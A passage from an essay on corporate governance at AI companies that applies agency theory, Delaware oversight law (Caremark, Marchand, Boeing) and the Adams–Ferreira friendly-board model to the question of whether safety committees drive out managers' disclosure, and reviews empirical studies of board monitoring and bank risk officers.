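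The 40% in the example is an assumption, and the record of auditors and credit raters who also gave advice is a better guide to the real effect. The example also assumes that the manager knows about the gap. If her team has missed it, no penalty will change her decision, and the monitor is useful only if it finds the gap and reports it. In such cases, as in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, a monitor's skill matters more than its power to deter.

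### Who is the principal?

Shareholders are the obvious principals in Jensen and Meckling's account, but the victim of an attack that uses the company's model is not a principal. *What Stakeholder Capitalism Can Learn from Jensen and Meckling* (Edmans, 2021) describes agency costs as losses that arise when managers don't act in shareholders' interests. By that definition, a release that enriches shareholders but harms a stranger may involve no agency cost.

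Jensen and Meckling are not very worried about agency costs because the owner who creates the relationship bears them and so has a strong reason to keep them low. This reasoning fails when the public bears the harm. Investors pay less for shares in a company whose managers may waste their money, but they don't pay less because the company may harm other people, unless they expect it to have to pay for that harm.

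Suppose that launching on time is worth 100 to the shareholders and that the gap in the filter will cause expected harm of 300, of which the company would bear 60 through lawsuits and lost customers. The launch would still leave the shareholders 40 better off and everybody else 240 worse off. Even if a monitor entirely independent of the managers finds the gap and reports it to the directors, directors who serve only the shareholders will approve the launch.

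When shareholders and managers both gain from speed, a monitor loyal to the shareholders may not protect safety, because it has no reason to stop a risk that the shareholders would accept. It will still catch a manager who takes risks that the shareholders would reject.

One remedy is to make the company pay for more of the harm. In this example, shareholders would want to stop the launch once they had to bear more than 100 of the 300. But a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and the victims may never be able to prove which model the attacker used. Another remedy is to give the monitor a different principal, as OpenAI's restructuring did by tying safety decisions to the mission. But the public can't vote out a safety committee that fails it, so someone else, such as an attorney general, has to act on its behalf, and that person is another agent with their own interests.

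Shareholders don't always gain when an AI company moves quickly. A pension fund that owns part of the company may also own part of other companies whose networks are at risk, and a bad enough accident can cost shareholders far more than a delay.

### The duty of American directors

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and again in March 2019, killing everyone on board both times and costing the company and its investors billions of dollars. Some stockholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Vice Chancellor Zurn (2021) called the dead and their families the primary victims. But the claim before her belonged to Boeing, because corporate law also treats the company and its stockholders as victims. The directors' duty of oversight protects passengers only indirectly, through the losses their deaths cause the company.

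The duty comes from *Caremark*, a 1996 decision in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. The state's Supreme Court confirmed it in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. Directors can breach it by making no attempt to set up a system that reports problems to them, or by setting one up and then deliberately failing to monitor it. Stockholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Delaware judges have repeatedly called this possibly the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

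In *Marchand*, the Delaware Supreme Court let such a claim proceed against Blue Bell's directors after three people died from ice cream contaminated with listeria, a dangerous bacterium. According to the complaint, managers had received five positive tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. The board's 2014 minutes recorded no discussion of them, although the directors heard in September that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety, and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell had hired an independent laboratory to test its products, but the managers who received the results did not pass them on to the board.

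The directors pointed out that regulators inspected the plants and that managers regularly told them about operations. Strine accepted neither as a substitute for the directors having a system of their own. Managers at any company will tell the board something about operations, so if that were enough, every board would meet the duty.

Zurn applied the same reasoning to Boeing. No board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and a former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" it. After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, wrote to the directors when he chose to and assured them that the plane was safe. There was no sign that they had pressed him for more. In February 2019 they decided to delay their own investigation. They first heard from the heads of engineering and safety at the commercial aircraft division in April, after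 the second crash. Zurn held that, for a risk this central to the business, directors can't rely on reports that managers send at their own discretion.

Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the ruling in a series of product-safety cases in which independent directors may be personally liable. But Zurn decided only whether the case could continue, and she dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The case settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*, so no trial tested the allegations against the directors.

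These rulings leave directors free to take advice. Strine lists outside monitors, auditors and consultants among the things that have helped boards defeat such claims. A board also doesn't have to separate monitoring from advising, since the same directors may both advise the chief executive and question him. But they cannot leave oversight of a critical safety risk to him and wait for him to report. An AI company's board could ask a council of experts how to test a filter, but it would still need a regular way to learn whether the filter had failed.

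The legal minimum is low, because courts ask whether directors tried in good faith to set up a monitoring system and don't judge how well it worked. In *Stone*, the directors won although the bank had paid $50 million in fines, because they had put real resources into compliance. Blue Bell and Boeing also sold heavily regulated products whose safety was plainly essential to the business, and a court would have to decide which risks from an AI model are comparable. In *AI Safety*, the lawyers Kumayama, Levi and colleagues recommend that directors ask whether an AI tool has been tested for safety before deployment. Under *Caremark*, directors who asked once and accepted a reassuring answer could still be liable.

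### What if managers can be trusted?

Agency theory assumes that managers act in their own interest. *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson, 1997) describes another kind of manager, the steward, who identifies with the organisation and gets more satisfaction from serving it than from serving herself. A steward works best when she is trusted and has room to use her judgement, and close control weakens the motivation that makes her valuable.

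Stewardship theorists accept that some managers are self-interested. In their account, the manager and the principal each choose how to treat the other, and problems arise when their choices don't match. A self-interested manager takes advantage of a principal who trusts her. A steward feels betrayed if the principal polices her, and may start to behave like the self-interested manager he feared. The organisation does best when both choose stewardship.

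This is plausible for many people who work on AI safety. Some of them chose the work because the risks worry them, and an engineer who would have stayed late to test long conversations may stop once the company treats her as a suspect. But a steward serves her organisation, and the organisation may gain from taking risks with other people's safety. Muilenburg joined Boeing in 1985 and spent his career there. According to the complaint, he treated the first crash largely as a public relations problem, which loyalty to Boeing would explain about as well as self-interest does.

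A steward can also be wrong. The filter manager may sincerely but mistakenly believe that single messages are the only serious threat, and a second person could find the mistake whatever the manager's motives. So stewardship theory is a better argument against suspicion and punishment than against checking. A company could avoid accusing anyone by having someone routinely repeat every team's tests.

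To find out which theory fits its managers, a company could check who had known about the gaps that came to light after release. If managers often knew and said nothing, agency theory fits better. If nobody knew, the teams needed more skill or more time. If the managers had reported the gaps but their superiors released the model anyway, closer monitoring of the managers would have targeted the wrong people.

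An experiment would be more convincing. A company with many product teams could choose some at random for closer checks, then have outside testers examine every team's filter in the same way. Agency theory predicts fewer known gaps in the filters of the teams checked more closely. Stewardship theory predicts that those teams will do less of what the rules don't require, such as running extra tests or raising vague worries. The outside testers are essential because reported worries could fall either because the filters had improved or because people had stopped speaking up. Even then, the results would mostly concern small gaps in ordinary releases, and managers who are candid about those may behave differently when the company's most important launch of the year is at stake.

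Without such evidence, the choice depends partly on how many stewards a company has and how easily monitoring discourages them from reporting. Suppose 40 managers each know of a different serious gap, and 36 would report theirs unprompted. Leaving deterrence aside, a monitor that finds half of all hidden gaps would reduce the number hidden from four to two. But if monitoring led more than four of the 36 to keep quiet as well, more gaps would stay hidden than without a monitor.

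## How can monitoring drive out advice?

A manager may stop volunteering what she knows because she feels distrusted. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive withholds information from a sufficiently independent board because he calculates that its advice isn't worth the risk of being overruled. A company can also lose advice when nobody hides anything, because managers put less effort into finding problems and ideas or because checking takes up the advisers' time.

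### The friendly-board model

In Adams and Ferreira's model, a company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive knows which set of projects is worth considering. The directors have the expertise to find the best project in a set, but they have time to investigate only one, so their expertise is useless unless they know which set to investigate. Sometimes they find this out themselves, but otherwise the chief executive has to tell them.

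The shareholders want the most valuable project. The chief executive prefers one that differs from it by a fixed amount, and he also values being in control. Adams and Ferreira suggest that he may enjoy power for its own sake, or that his subordinates and other employers may think less of him once a board has overruled him. Events happen in this order:

1. The shareholders choose how independent the board will be. The more independent the directors, the less it costs them to oppose the chief executive.
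2. The chief executive learns which set of projects matters, and either tells the directors or keeps quiet.
3. The directors investigate and decide how hard to monitor him.
4. If the monitoring succeeds, the board imposes its own choice of project. If it fails, the board gives advice and he chooses.

The directors decide how hard to monitor the CEO only after hearing what he tells them, so they can't credibly promise to leave him alone. A board that doesn't know which projects matter gains little by taking over, because it would have to guess which one to choose. Once the CEO has told the directors, they can pick the best project themselves, so they try harder to take control.

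Let *M* be his uncertainty about the best project without the board's advice, and *e* the uncertainty that remains after it. Let *b* be the value he puts on control and *I* the board's independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. He discloses if

*M* − *e* + *Ie*(*e* − *b*) ≥ 0.

The benefit of advice to the CEO is *M* − *e*. Disclosure makes the board monitor him more intensively, by *Ie*. Each unit of extra monitoring reduces his payoff by *b* through lost control but raises it by *e*, because a well-informed board at least chooses well when it overrules him. If he values control enough for *b* to exceed *e*, his net loss from disclosure rises with the board's independence, while the benefit of advice stays the same. There may therefore be a limit to how independent a board can be before he stops disclosing information to it. If he valued control twice as much, that limit would fall by slightly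 more than half.

Part of the formula favours disclosure even to a tough board, because a manager who expects the board to interfere whatever she does has some reason to give it the information it needs to interfere sensibly. Suppose a committee is uneasy about releasing the model with the doubtful filter but doesn't know about the problem with long conversations. It might order three more weeks of tests on single messages, which would delay the launch without fixing anything.

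In the version of the paper that Adams and Ferreira circulated in 2003, the chief executive feared for his job instead. The directors were already satisfied with him, so if more evidence about his ability changed their minds, it would be for the worse. The filter manager's position may be closer to this one. A gap in the filter reflects badly on her as well as on the model, so she might hide it even from a committee that never delayed anything.

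### When is a friendlier board better?

If the chief executive doesn't care much about control, shareholders should choose a fully independent board, because he will talk to it anyway and the shareholders will get both good advice and strong monitoring.

If the chief executive cares more about control, shareholders have to choose between a friendlier board, as independent as it can be while he still talks to it, and a fully independent board that he won't talk to. The friendlier board is better when his information is valuable and the directors are unlikely to get it any other way. But the more he values control, the friendlier the board has to be. Unless the directors depend on him for nearly everything they know, his information eventually stops being worth the weaker monitoring, and shareholders do better with a fully independent board. So Adams and Ferreira defend friendly boards only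 for chief executives who value control a moderate amount, or whose directors have almost no other source of information.

They also argue that friendly directors give more honest advice. Directors who want a different project from the chief executive have a reason to slant their advice to steer him. He knows this and discounts what they tell him, so he learns less from them. The same could happen to a safety expert who would like to delay most launches. If she calls every weakness serious, the manager can't tell which ones really are. An adviser who is known to want the launch to succeed may find it easier to persuade the manager to delay it. However, directors who share the chief executive's aims also make worse choices for shareholders when they take control.

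In this model, "better" means better for shareholders, who may choose a friendlier board than the public would want. The claim about disclosure doesn't depend on whom the board serves, because the chief executive makes the same calculation about any board that might overrule him.

### Two boards

Adams and Ferreira then divide the work between a management board, which has the expertise and only advises, and a supervisory board, which has no specialised knowledge and only monitors. The chief executive now tells the management board everything, since doing so cannot weaken his control. He tells the supervisory board nothing unless he puts very little value on control. Shareholders should therefore make the supervisory board fully independent, because this won't reduce what he tells it.

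The drawback is that supervisors whom the chief executive tells nothing can monitor only when they learn the facts themselves. If they do so in one case out of five, they do on average a fifth of the monitoring that a fully informed, independent board would do. Shareholders are therefore better off with a single board, even a fairly friendly one, unless the chief executive values control so much that he would tell a single board nothing unless it was very weak. In that case, two boards are better.

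This result requires the management board not to tell the supervisory board what it hears. Adams and Ferreira note that if the two boards communicated perfectly, they would not really differ from a single board. Such secrecy may be tolerable for a business strategy, but for the safety of an AI model, it would mean that an expert who knew about a dangerous gap had to stay silent while the directors approved the launch. Many experts would refuse to work on those terms, and a company that offered them would look terrible after an accident. But each exception to the secrecy gives the manager another reason to be careful about what she tells her advisers.

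The advisers in this arrangement should also share the chief executive's aims completely, so that they have no reason to distort their advice, while the supervisors should share the shareholders' aims. In AI safety, the ideal adviser would then want the product to succeed as much as the product team does. That is reasonable if her job is to help build a better filter, but it makes her a poor person to rely on for a warning.

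### The release, with numbers

A simpler calculation shows how the disclosure problem might look to the filter manager. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from Adams and Ferreira's model.

Suppose she can tell an oversight body about the gap. Its members would give her advice worth 6 to her, because their two-day test would save her team weeks of guessing. But the body would delay the launch with probability *q*, and she would lose 20 from a delay. Disclosure is therefore worth 6 − 20*q* to her. Keeping quiet is worth 0, so she gains by disclosing only if *q* is below 0.3.

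Suppose a friendly board delays the launch in 25% of the cases in which it hears of such a gap, and a strict board does so in 50%. She gains 1 by telling the friendly board, so she tells it, but she would lose 4 by telling the strict board, so she doesn't. If neither board has another source of information, the friendly board delays 25% of these launches and the strict board delays none.

The strict board can change this by looking for gaps itself. Let *d* be the probability that it finds a gap she has hidden. If it finds one, it delays the launch as often as it would have if she had disclosed the gap, and she also receives a penalty of 30 for concealment. With *q* at 0.5, she loses *d*(10 + 30) on average if she hides the gap and 4 if she discloses it, so disclosure is again at least as good for her once *d* reaches 0.1.

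If *d* is 0.05, she keeps quiet, and the strict board delays only 2.5% of these launches. If *d* rises to 0.1, she loses nothing by talking, and the board delays half of them. In this example, a small improvement in the board's access makes the strict board much safer than the friendly one.

| Chance of delay after disclosure (*q*) | Value to her of disclosing | Discovery chance needed, penalty of 30 | Discovery chance needed, no penalty |
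|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +2 | None | None |
| 0.4 | −2 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | −8 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | −12 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

This result depends heavily on the penalty, and Adams and Ferreira rule out penalties for silence in their own model. They argue that directors spend little time at the company and may not know what information they need. If the chief executive often has nothing to report, directors can't tell whether he is hiding something, so punishing him for saying nothing isn't worthwhile.

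An AI company is in a better position, because tests leave records that can show what a manager knew. But this manager only suspects a gap, and she can avoid creating a record by not running the test. Suppose the company punishes only people who knew about a gap. With *q* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1, she loses 4 on average whether she discloses a known gap or hides it. If the gap exists and she never checks, she loses only 1. She would look for the gap and report it only if *d* reached 0.4, as in the column without a penalty. A harsh penalty for concealment may therefore lead managers to avoid checking for gaps.

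### Less initiative

Adams and Ferreira choose to assume that the chief executive gets his information without effort. Other economists have studied how the effort people put into gathering information changes when someone else can take over the decision.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision, which depends on who has the information. If a board approves every launch based on the manager's summary, the board has formal authority, but the manager has most of the real authority. Giving her more real authority encourages her to take initiative, but the board loses some control.

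Tight control can be the right policy when a decision has to be made and still do harm beforehand. Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997), in *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, make this argument about shareholders with large stakes. Managers who expect such owners to intervene show less initiative and put less effort into things that no contract can specify.

Suppose the filter manager wonders whether a filter that reads the whole conversation would work better. A rough version would take her a month of evenings to build, and she may never start if she expects a committee to give any promising safeguard to another team. Even if the committee is right to reassign the work every time because the other team is better at it, it would see fewer new ideas as a result. It would also have trouble noticing the loss, since ideas that nobody worked on would leave no record.

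Rules about disclosure don't help with this, because the manager has nothing to disclose. A separate adviser with no power over her helps only a little if another body can still take the project away. But the prospect of a check can make people work harder. If she knows a reviewer always asks about long conversations, she will probably test them before the meeting. I expect monitoring to increase effort on whatever the reviewer is known to ask about and reduce it on work nobody has asked for.

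### Less time

Checking also takes hours that the same people could have spent on advice. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a person has several tasks and an employer can measure only some of them well, strong rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the rest. Monitoring is easier to measure because it produces minutes, signed reviews and completed checklists, whereas the only evidence of good advice may be a better filter. Directors who may have to prove in court that they monitored a risk have a reason to put monitoring first when time is short.

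Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, in *The Cost of Intense Board Monitoring*, ask whether too much oversight leads to worse advice in this way. Advice can suffer even if managers are completely open, so making them more candid won't prevent the problem. Splitting a body in two won't prevent it either if the same few experts have to staff both halves. A company can relieve the shortage by paying for more experts or more of their time, although few people may know how to attack a new kind of filter.

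Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010), in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, model a similar trade-off on a board with a fixed number of seats. Some directors specialise in monitoring and may uncover what the chief executive knows. The others specialise in advising and may discover something useful that he doesn't know. Under the formula in their numerical example, a ten-member board with five monitors has a 57% chance of each. With eight monitors, the chance of learning what he knows rises to 72%, but the chance of discovering something new falls to 36%. They chose the formula for illustration, so the percentages aren't estimates for real boards.

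### Why a powerful chief executive might want monitors

Baldenius and colleagues find that a chief executive who can choose his own directors avoids monitors when his wishes are close to the shareholders', but may not do so when their wishes are further apart.

In the model, the CEO wants to invest more than is good for shareholders. The board decides in advance whether to make the investment decision itself or leave it to the CEO. Directors who are good at discovering information have a reason to keep the decision, because they can then use everything they learn. If the CEO decided, they could only advise him, and some of their information would be lost because neither side fully trusts the other. A board full of monitors has less knowledge of its own to contribute, so it is more willing to let him decide. It can veto his choice if it learns what he knows and sees that he has ignored that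 information.

A chief executive may want more monitors on the board than shareholders do, because he would rather have directors watch him closely than make the decision for him. Baldenius and colleagues prove this for a chief executive whose bias is just large enough that the shareholders' preferred board would take the decision away from him. If his bias is much larger, the board will take over whoever sits on it, so he gains nothing by adding monitors.

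A rule that requires more monitors can then backfire. It can help shareholders only when the manager's bias is fairly small and he would otherwise choose too few monitors. When the bias is larger, any rule that changes the board's makeup moves it further from what shareholders need, so the rule may do harm in the companies where managers and shareholders conflict most.

The chief executive can also gain control by choosing complicated projects that he understands much better than the directors do. *Board composition and CEO power* (2014), the journal version of the paper, concludes that shareholders may respond by choosing a board made up mostly of advisers. At an AI company, an executive might favour safety evidence that only his own teams can interpret. A committee of compliance specialists would have to rely on the teams' interpretation, whereas people who had built and attacked such systems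 could form their own view.

This is a useful warning against filling a safety committee with people who can only check whether the company followed its procedures. But the model assumes that directors act in shareholders' interests even when the chief executive has picked them, which is doubtful if the chief executive is powerful enough to pick them. It also lets the board delegate the decision, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release after the executives have decided on it. The executives could still have most of the real authority if the committee's members didn't understand the evidence.

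### Where the argument weakens

Adams and Ferreira expect friendliness to matter less as directors get better access to hard information, because directors will then depend less on what a chief executive chooses to tell them. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial statements. They also warn that making a board more independent will not improve governance unless its access to information improves too.

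Independent access ought to work well for AI models. A monitor with access to the model can test it in long conversations without asking the filter manager's permission, whereas directors can't run an experiment to find out whether a proposed merger will work. Staying silent protects the manager less if the monitor could find the gap in an afternoon. Access helps less with things that aren't in the model or the records, such as an engineer's vague unease or a manager's plan to drop a test next month. The monitor also has to think of testing long conversations, and a hint from the manager may be the quickest way to learn that they matter.

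Compulsory disclosure has similar limits. A company can require managers to hand over every test result and check later whether they did. It can hardly require them to report every suspicion, and a long list of trivial worries would be nearly as unhelpful as silence. A duty to report results also works badly if managers can choose which tests to run. The company would have to make some tests compulsory too, which is practical only for known weaknesses.

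Another objection is that the two jobs may not be separable. *Corporate governance myths* (Brickley and Zimmerman, 2010) lists as a myth the belief that outside directors have separate roles of advising managers and monitoring them. The filter shows why someone might agree. An engineer who knows enough to suggest a test on long conversations can also notice that the team never ran one. A monitor without that knowledge would see a report in which every test had passed, and might reasonably conclude that the filter worked.

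If good monitoring and good advice need the same expertise, a company that separates them must find two sets of experts or accept that one of its bodies will understand less. Adams and Ferreira's two-board model avoids this difficulty by assuming that the supervisory board, which has no specialised knowledge, understands the decision whenever it learns the relevant facts. A real safety committee might have every test result and still not notice what was missing.

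Even with shared expertise, the manager still has a reason to keep quiet. She may be more reluctant to mention long conversations to an expert who can delay her launch, because an expert will see at once how serious the problem is. But the expert is more likely to find the gap without her help, which makes silence riskier. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the expert can examine without her.

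## What does the evidence from company boards show?

Nobody keeps a record of what chief executives decide not to tell their boards, so researchers look for the effects of that silence. Most test whether companies whose boards monitor more do worse at things that need good advice, such as buying another company. Several studies suggest they do, but it is much less clear that managers' silence is the reason.

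### Directors on several committees

Listed American companies have three main monitoring committees, which deal with the accounts, executives' pay and the nomination of directors. *The costs of intense board monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) defines a board's monitoring as intense if most of its independent directors sit on at least two of the three. The paper applies this definition to companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares, from 1998 to 2006.

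These boards were better monitors. They were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor financial results and overpaid him less, and managers inflated reported profits less. But the companies also made worse acquisitions, took longer to complete them, and innovated less, judging by their research spending and the quality of their patents. The companies' market value was lower relative to their assets (a ratio called Tobin's q), so the weaker advice seems to have cost shareholders more than the better monitoring gained them.

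The losses were larger at companies that needed more advice, such as those with complex operations. Crowding out would produce this pattern, so the result is less likely to be a coincidence.

Faleye and colleagues suggest that a chief executive takes on risky research only if he thinks the board will support him when the research fails. If he expects a hostile board, he picks safe, routine projects. This differs from Adams and Ferreira's model, because he could tell the directors everything he knows and still choose safe projects. The directors may also have been too busy to give much advice. In a random sample of 40 large companies, the three committees together held an average of 12 meetings per company in 2000 and 19 in 2011, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Trouble With Too Much Board Oversight*. Any of these causes would lead to worse acquisitions, so we can't distinguish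 between them from the results.

The main weakness is that companies largely choose how to staff their committees. Directors who already distrust management may take on more committee work, and management may then be to blame for the bad acquisitions. Counting committee seats is also a crude way to measure how hard directors monitor. If a board has five independent directors and three committees of three, sharing the nine seats evenly puts four directors on two committees each. A board with nine independent directors could avoid any overlap, so a fair comparison has to allow for board size.

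"Intense" is also a strong word for what the researchers measured. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 65% of S&P 1500 companies met the definition by 2004, up from 48% in 2000. These were ordinary boards with a lot of committee work, and probably few were as strict as the board that the chief executive tells nothing in the model.

### Committees without managers

In *Death by committee?*, Adams, Ragunathan and Tumarkin (2021) studied committees made up entirely of outside directors. Such committees accounted for 25% of all director meetings in 1996 and 45% by 2010.

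Managers can attend these committees' meetings by invitation but can't vote. Adams and colleagues use Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to explain why this may matter. A manager who belongs to a committee helps make its decisions, so he has a reason to share what he knows. A manager who attends as a guest can influence decisions only through what he tells the members, so he has a reason to be selective.

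The study tested whether outside directors really knew less by looking at what happened when those directors bought their own company's shares. A purchase by a well-informed director should impress other investors and be profitable. At companies that moved more meetings into outsider-only committees, the market reacted less favourably to outside directors' purchases, and the purchases performed worse over the medium term. This evidence is unusually direct because it concerns what directors know, not just how the company performs. However, it covers only their knowledge of the company's prospects, and a director can be well informed about next year's profits without knowing that a product is dangerous.

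They also found worse decisions. A one standard deviation increase in the share of work done in these committees (roughly the difference between a typical company and one that uses them noticeably more) was associated with a 0.72% weaker market reaction when the company announced an acquisition. They estimated that an increase as large as the one around the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lowered Tobin's q, a measure of company value, by 2.49% when they measured the committees' work by meetings, but by only 0.45% when they measured it by stated responsibilities. These estimates are so far apart that the size of the loss is very uncertain.

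Companies whose boards rely heavily on committees may also differ in other ways. *Board executive committees, board decisions, and firm value* (2019) reports lower market values at companies with an executive committee, a small group of directors with broad power to act for the board. Chief executives usually sit on these committees, so excluding managers can't explain the lower values. Perhaps any small group that decides things on its own leaves the other directors less informed, or perhaps companies in difficulty create more committees.

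When OpenAI removed its executives from the Safety and Security Committee, they became guests who choose what to tell the committee. Studies of committees suggest that this has a drawback, though they can't show how large it is for safety.

### Directors' own accounts and the minutes

Adams (2009), in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles*, tested the friendly-board model with a questionnaire. In 2006 she sent it to all 1,372 resident directors of listed Swedish companies, except chief executives, and 502 replied. They rated statements, some about a recent strategic decision, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

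Most of the directors felt well informed. Their average rating was 4.8 for the statement that management had given them enough information about the decision. It was only 2.5 for the statement that they spent more time evaluating management than contributing to strategy. Adams used this second statement to identify directors who mainly monitor.

The more strongly directors agreed that they mainly monitor, the less they reported voicing their views. Each extra point of agreement lowered the estimated odds of a higher answer about speaking up by about 22%. These directors also felt that the chief executive valued their contributions less. The 126 chief executives who replied similarly said they valued directors' contributions more when they often asked them for advice, and less when the board mainly evaluated management.

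The model predicts that chief executives will share less information with directors who monitor them, but the survey gives this little support. Directors who mainly monitored reported receiving slightly less information, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Directors whom the chief executive often asked for advice felt better informed. This fits the model, although chief executives may simply ask the directors who already know the most.

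The result about speaking up is also weaker than it looks. The survey counts a director as a monitor if he says he spends relatively little time on strategy, and its question about voicing his views concerned a strategic decision. We would expect such directors to speak less on strategy anyway, so the survey can't show that monitoring made them speak less.

Monitors may also have their own reasons for keeping quiet. Mooney, Brown and Ward (2021), in *The effects of director tenure on monitoring and advising*, argue that a director can give advice alone and privately to a manager, but needs other directors' support to dismiss a chief executive or reject a merger. Raising a concern that nobody else shares can damage a director's standing with people who influence whether he keeps his seat. If this theoretical argument is right, a company can lose useful warnings because its monitors hold back,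 even when its managers are open with them.

Adams also found that directors who called the chief executive a friend advised him more but were no less likely to describe themselves as mainly monitors. This is mildly reassuring about friendly boards, but it relies on how directors describe themselves. Even W.J. Rankin, the Blue Bell director who owed his career to the chief executive's family, could sincerely have called himself a monitor.

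Board minutes are a useful check on later accounts of meetings because they are written at the time. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, read the minutes of board and committee meetings at 11 Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. About two thirds of the issues directors discussed were supervisory. Managers presented a single option on 99% of the issues, and the directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5%.

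These boards asked for more information on about 8% of the issues and took some initiative on about another 8%. In 63% of the meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's wishes. A board that rarely disagrees openly therefore isn't necessarily idle, since a request for more information can also delay a plan, as it has at OpenAI's safety committee.

Eleven companies with a government shareholder are a small and unusual sample. Minutes also leave out private calls before a meeting, when a chief executive may ask for advice or drop a proposal they expect the board to reject. If boards mostly give advice in private, the minutes will make them look more like pure monitors than they are.

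### When companies had no choice

Comparing companies that chose different boards can mislead, because a company that welcomes independent directors may already be open with outsiders. In 2003, new rules at the two main American stock exchanges, the NYSE and Nasdaq, required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. This gave researchers a better test, because some companies had to change their boards while others already complied and could serve as a comparison.

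Armstrong, Core and Guay (2014), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, compared up to 1,849 companies in 2000 and 2004. About 30% did not comply with the rule at the start. For each company, they calculated the smallest change that would satisfy the rule and used it to predict how much the board would change. For example, a board with two independent directors out of five needed at least one more. This method reduces the influence of the company's other choices at the time.

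Armstrong and colleagues' main measure comes from share trading. A dealer who fears that the other side knows more than she does will widen the gap between her buying and selling prices. The researchers estimated how much of the gap came from this fear. That part shrank by roughly 6% when the proportion of independent directors rose by 18 percentage points, the typical increase in their sample. Managers also published profit forecasts more often, and more analysts followed the companies.

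The friendly-board model could still hold even though managers became more open when they faced more independent boards, because the study measures what investors could find out. A chief executive can publish more forecasts while confiding less in directors. Armstrong and colleagues think managers are unlikely to volunteer information that could hurt them. They argue that independent directors therefore want more public information, which auditors, regulators and analysts also examine.

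The result is evidence against the model's assumption that directors' access to information is fixed. Real directors can push for better reporting, and some companies seem to have improved theirs before the new directors arrived, perhaps to attract them.

At some companies, the chief executive was in a strong position because insiders owned many shares or because many of the independent directors had joined during the chief executive's tenure. Profit forecasts at these companies became less precise after the change and, to some extent, less frequent. The other measures of openness showed no such difference, so this is only a hint that powerful managers hold back information. The study's main weakness is that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and several accounting scandals fell in the same four years. Companies that had to change their boards may have reacted to those events differently from companies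 that didn't.

Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010), in *When are outside directors effective?*, used the same wave of regulation to study performance. Adding outside directors improved performance where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened it where learning was hard. They measured this difficulty by how many analysts followed a company, how wrong the analysts' profit forecasts were, and how much the forecasts differed.

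A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues gave preliminary figures for 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. A one standard deviation increase in the share of outside directors lowered the yearly return on assets by 2.2 percentage points where information was hard to get and raised it by 1.6 points where it was easy to get. The average effect across all companies was close to zero, which may be why earlier researchers had trouble finding any effect of outside directors.

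This is good evidence that independent directors need access to information, but it isn't necessarily evidence of crowding out. Outsiders might not understand a complicated company, and so do badly there, even if the chief executive told them everything. The measure of how hard it is for outsiders to get information is also indirect. Analysts may disagree about a company because its future is uncertain, in which case its managers may not know much more than outsiders do.

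### Two boards where the law allows one

French companies have been able to choose between a single board and a two-tier board since 1966. *Freedom of choice between unitary and two-tier boards* (Belot, Ginglinger and colleagues, 2014) examined how companies made this choice. Companies tended to choose a single board where insiders knew much more than outsiders, and a two-tier board where the people in control had more opportunity to benefit themselves at other shareholders' expense. Companies with two-tier boards were also quicker to replace the chief executive after poor performance.

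The pattern broadly matches Adams and Ferreira's predictions about when one board is better and when two are. But the companies chose their own board structure, so the study can't show what would happen to a company that had to switch. Quick dismissal is also evidence only of monitoring, not of how good the advice was.

An AI company fits both descriptions. Its staff know far more about its models than any outsider, which favors a single board. But the company can also gain from a release whose harm would fall on other people, which favors a separate monitor. The French evidence doesn't show how to weigh these two considerations.

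### Banks and their risk officers

Ellul and Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013) is more closely related to safety. They scored large American bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's, and if the board committee in charge of risk had relevant experience and met often.

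Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with higher scores in one year also tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits in the next. The risk officers worked inside the banks, so they could see the loans and talk to the people who made them, but they also had enough standing to object. The main objection to this evidence is that cautious banks may be the ones that hire powerful risk officers. If a bank's leaders already disliked risky loans, the bank might have done just as well in the crisis without the officer.

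The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that didn't, and found no sign that either the committee or the officer reduced risk.

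A bank can satisfy such a rule by giving an existing employee a new title, whereas Ellul and Yerramilli's score depended on pay, experience and activity. So strong risk management may work even if such a rule doesn't. Or the earlier result may reflect only the caution of the banks that chose strong risk management. Regulators were also watching all large banks more closely after 2010, which left less risk for a new committee to remove.

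### Why the results differ

The studies use the word "monitoring" for quite different things, and they don't look for the same effects.

| Study | What counts as more monitoring | Who decided on it | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
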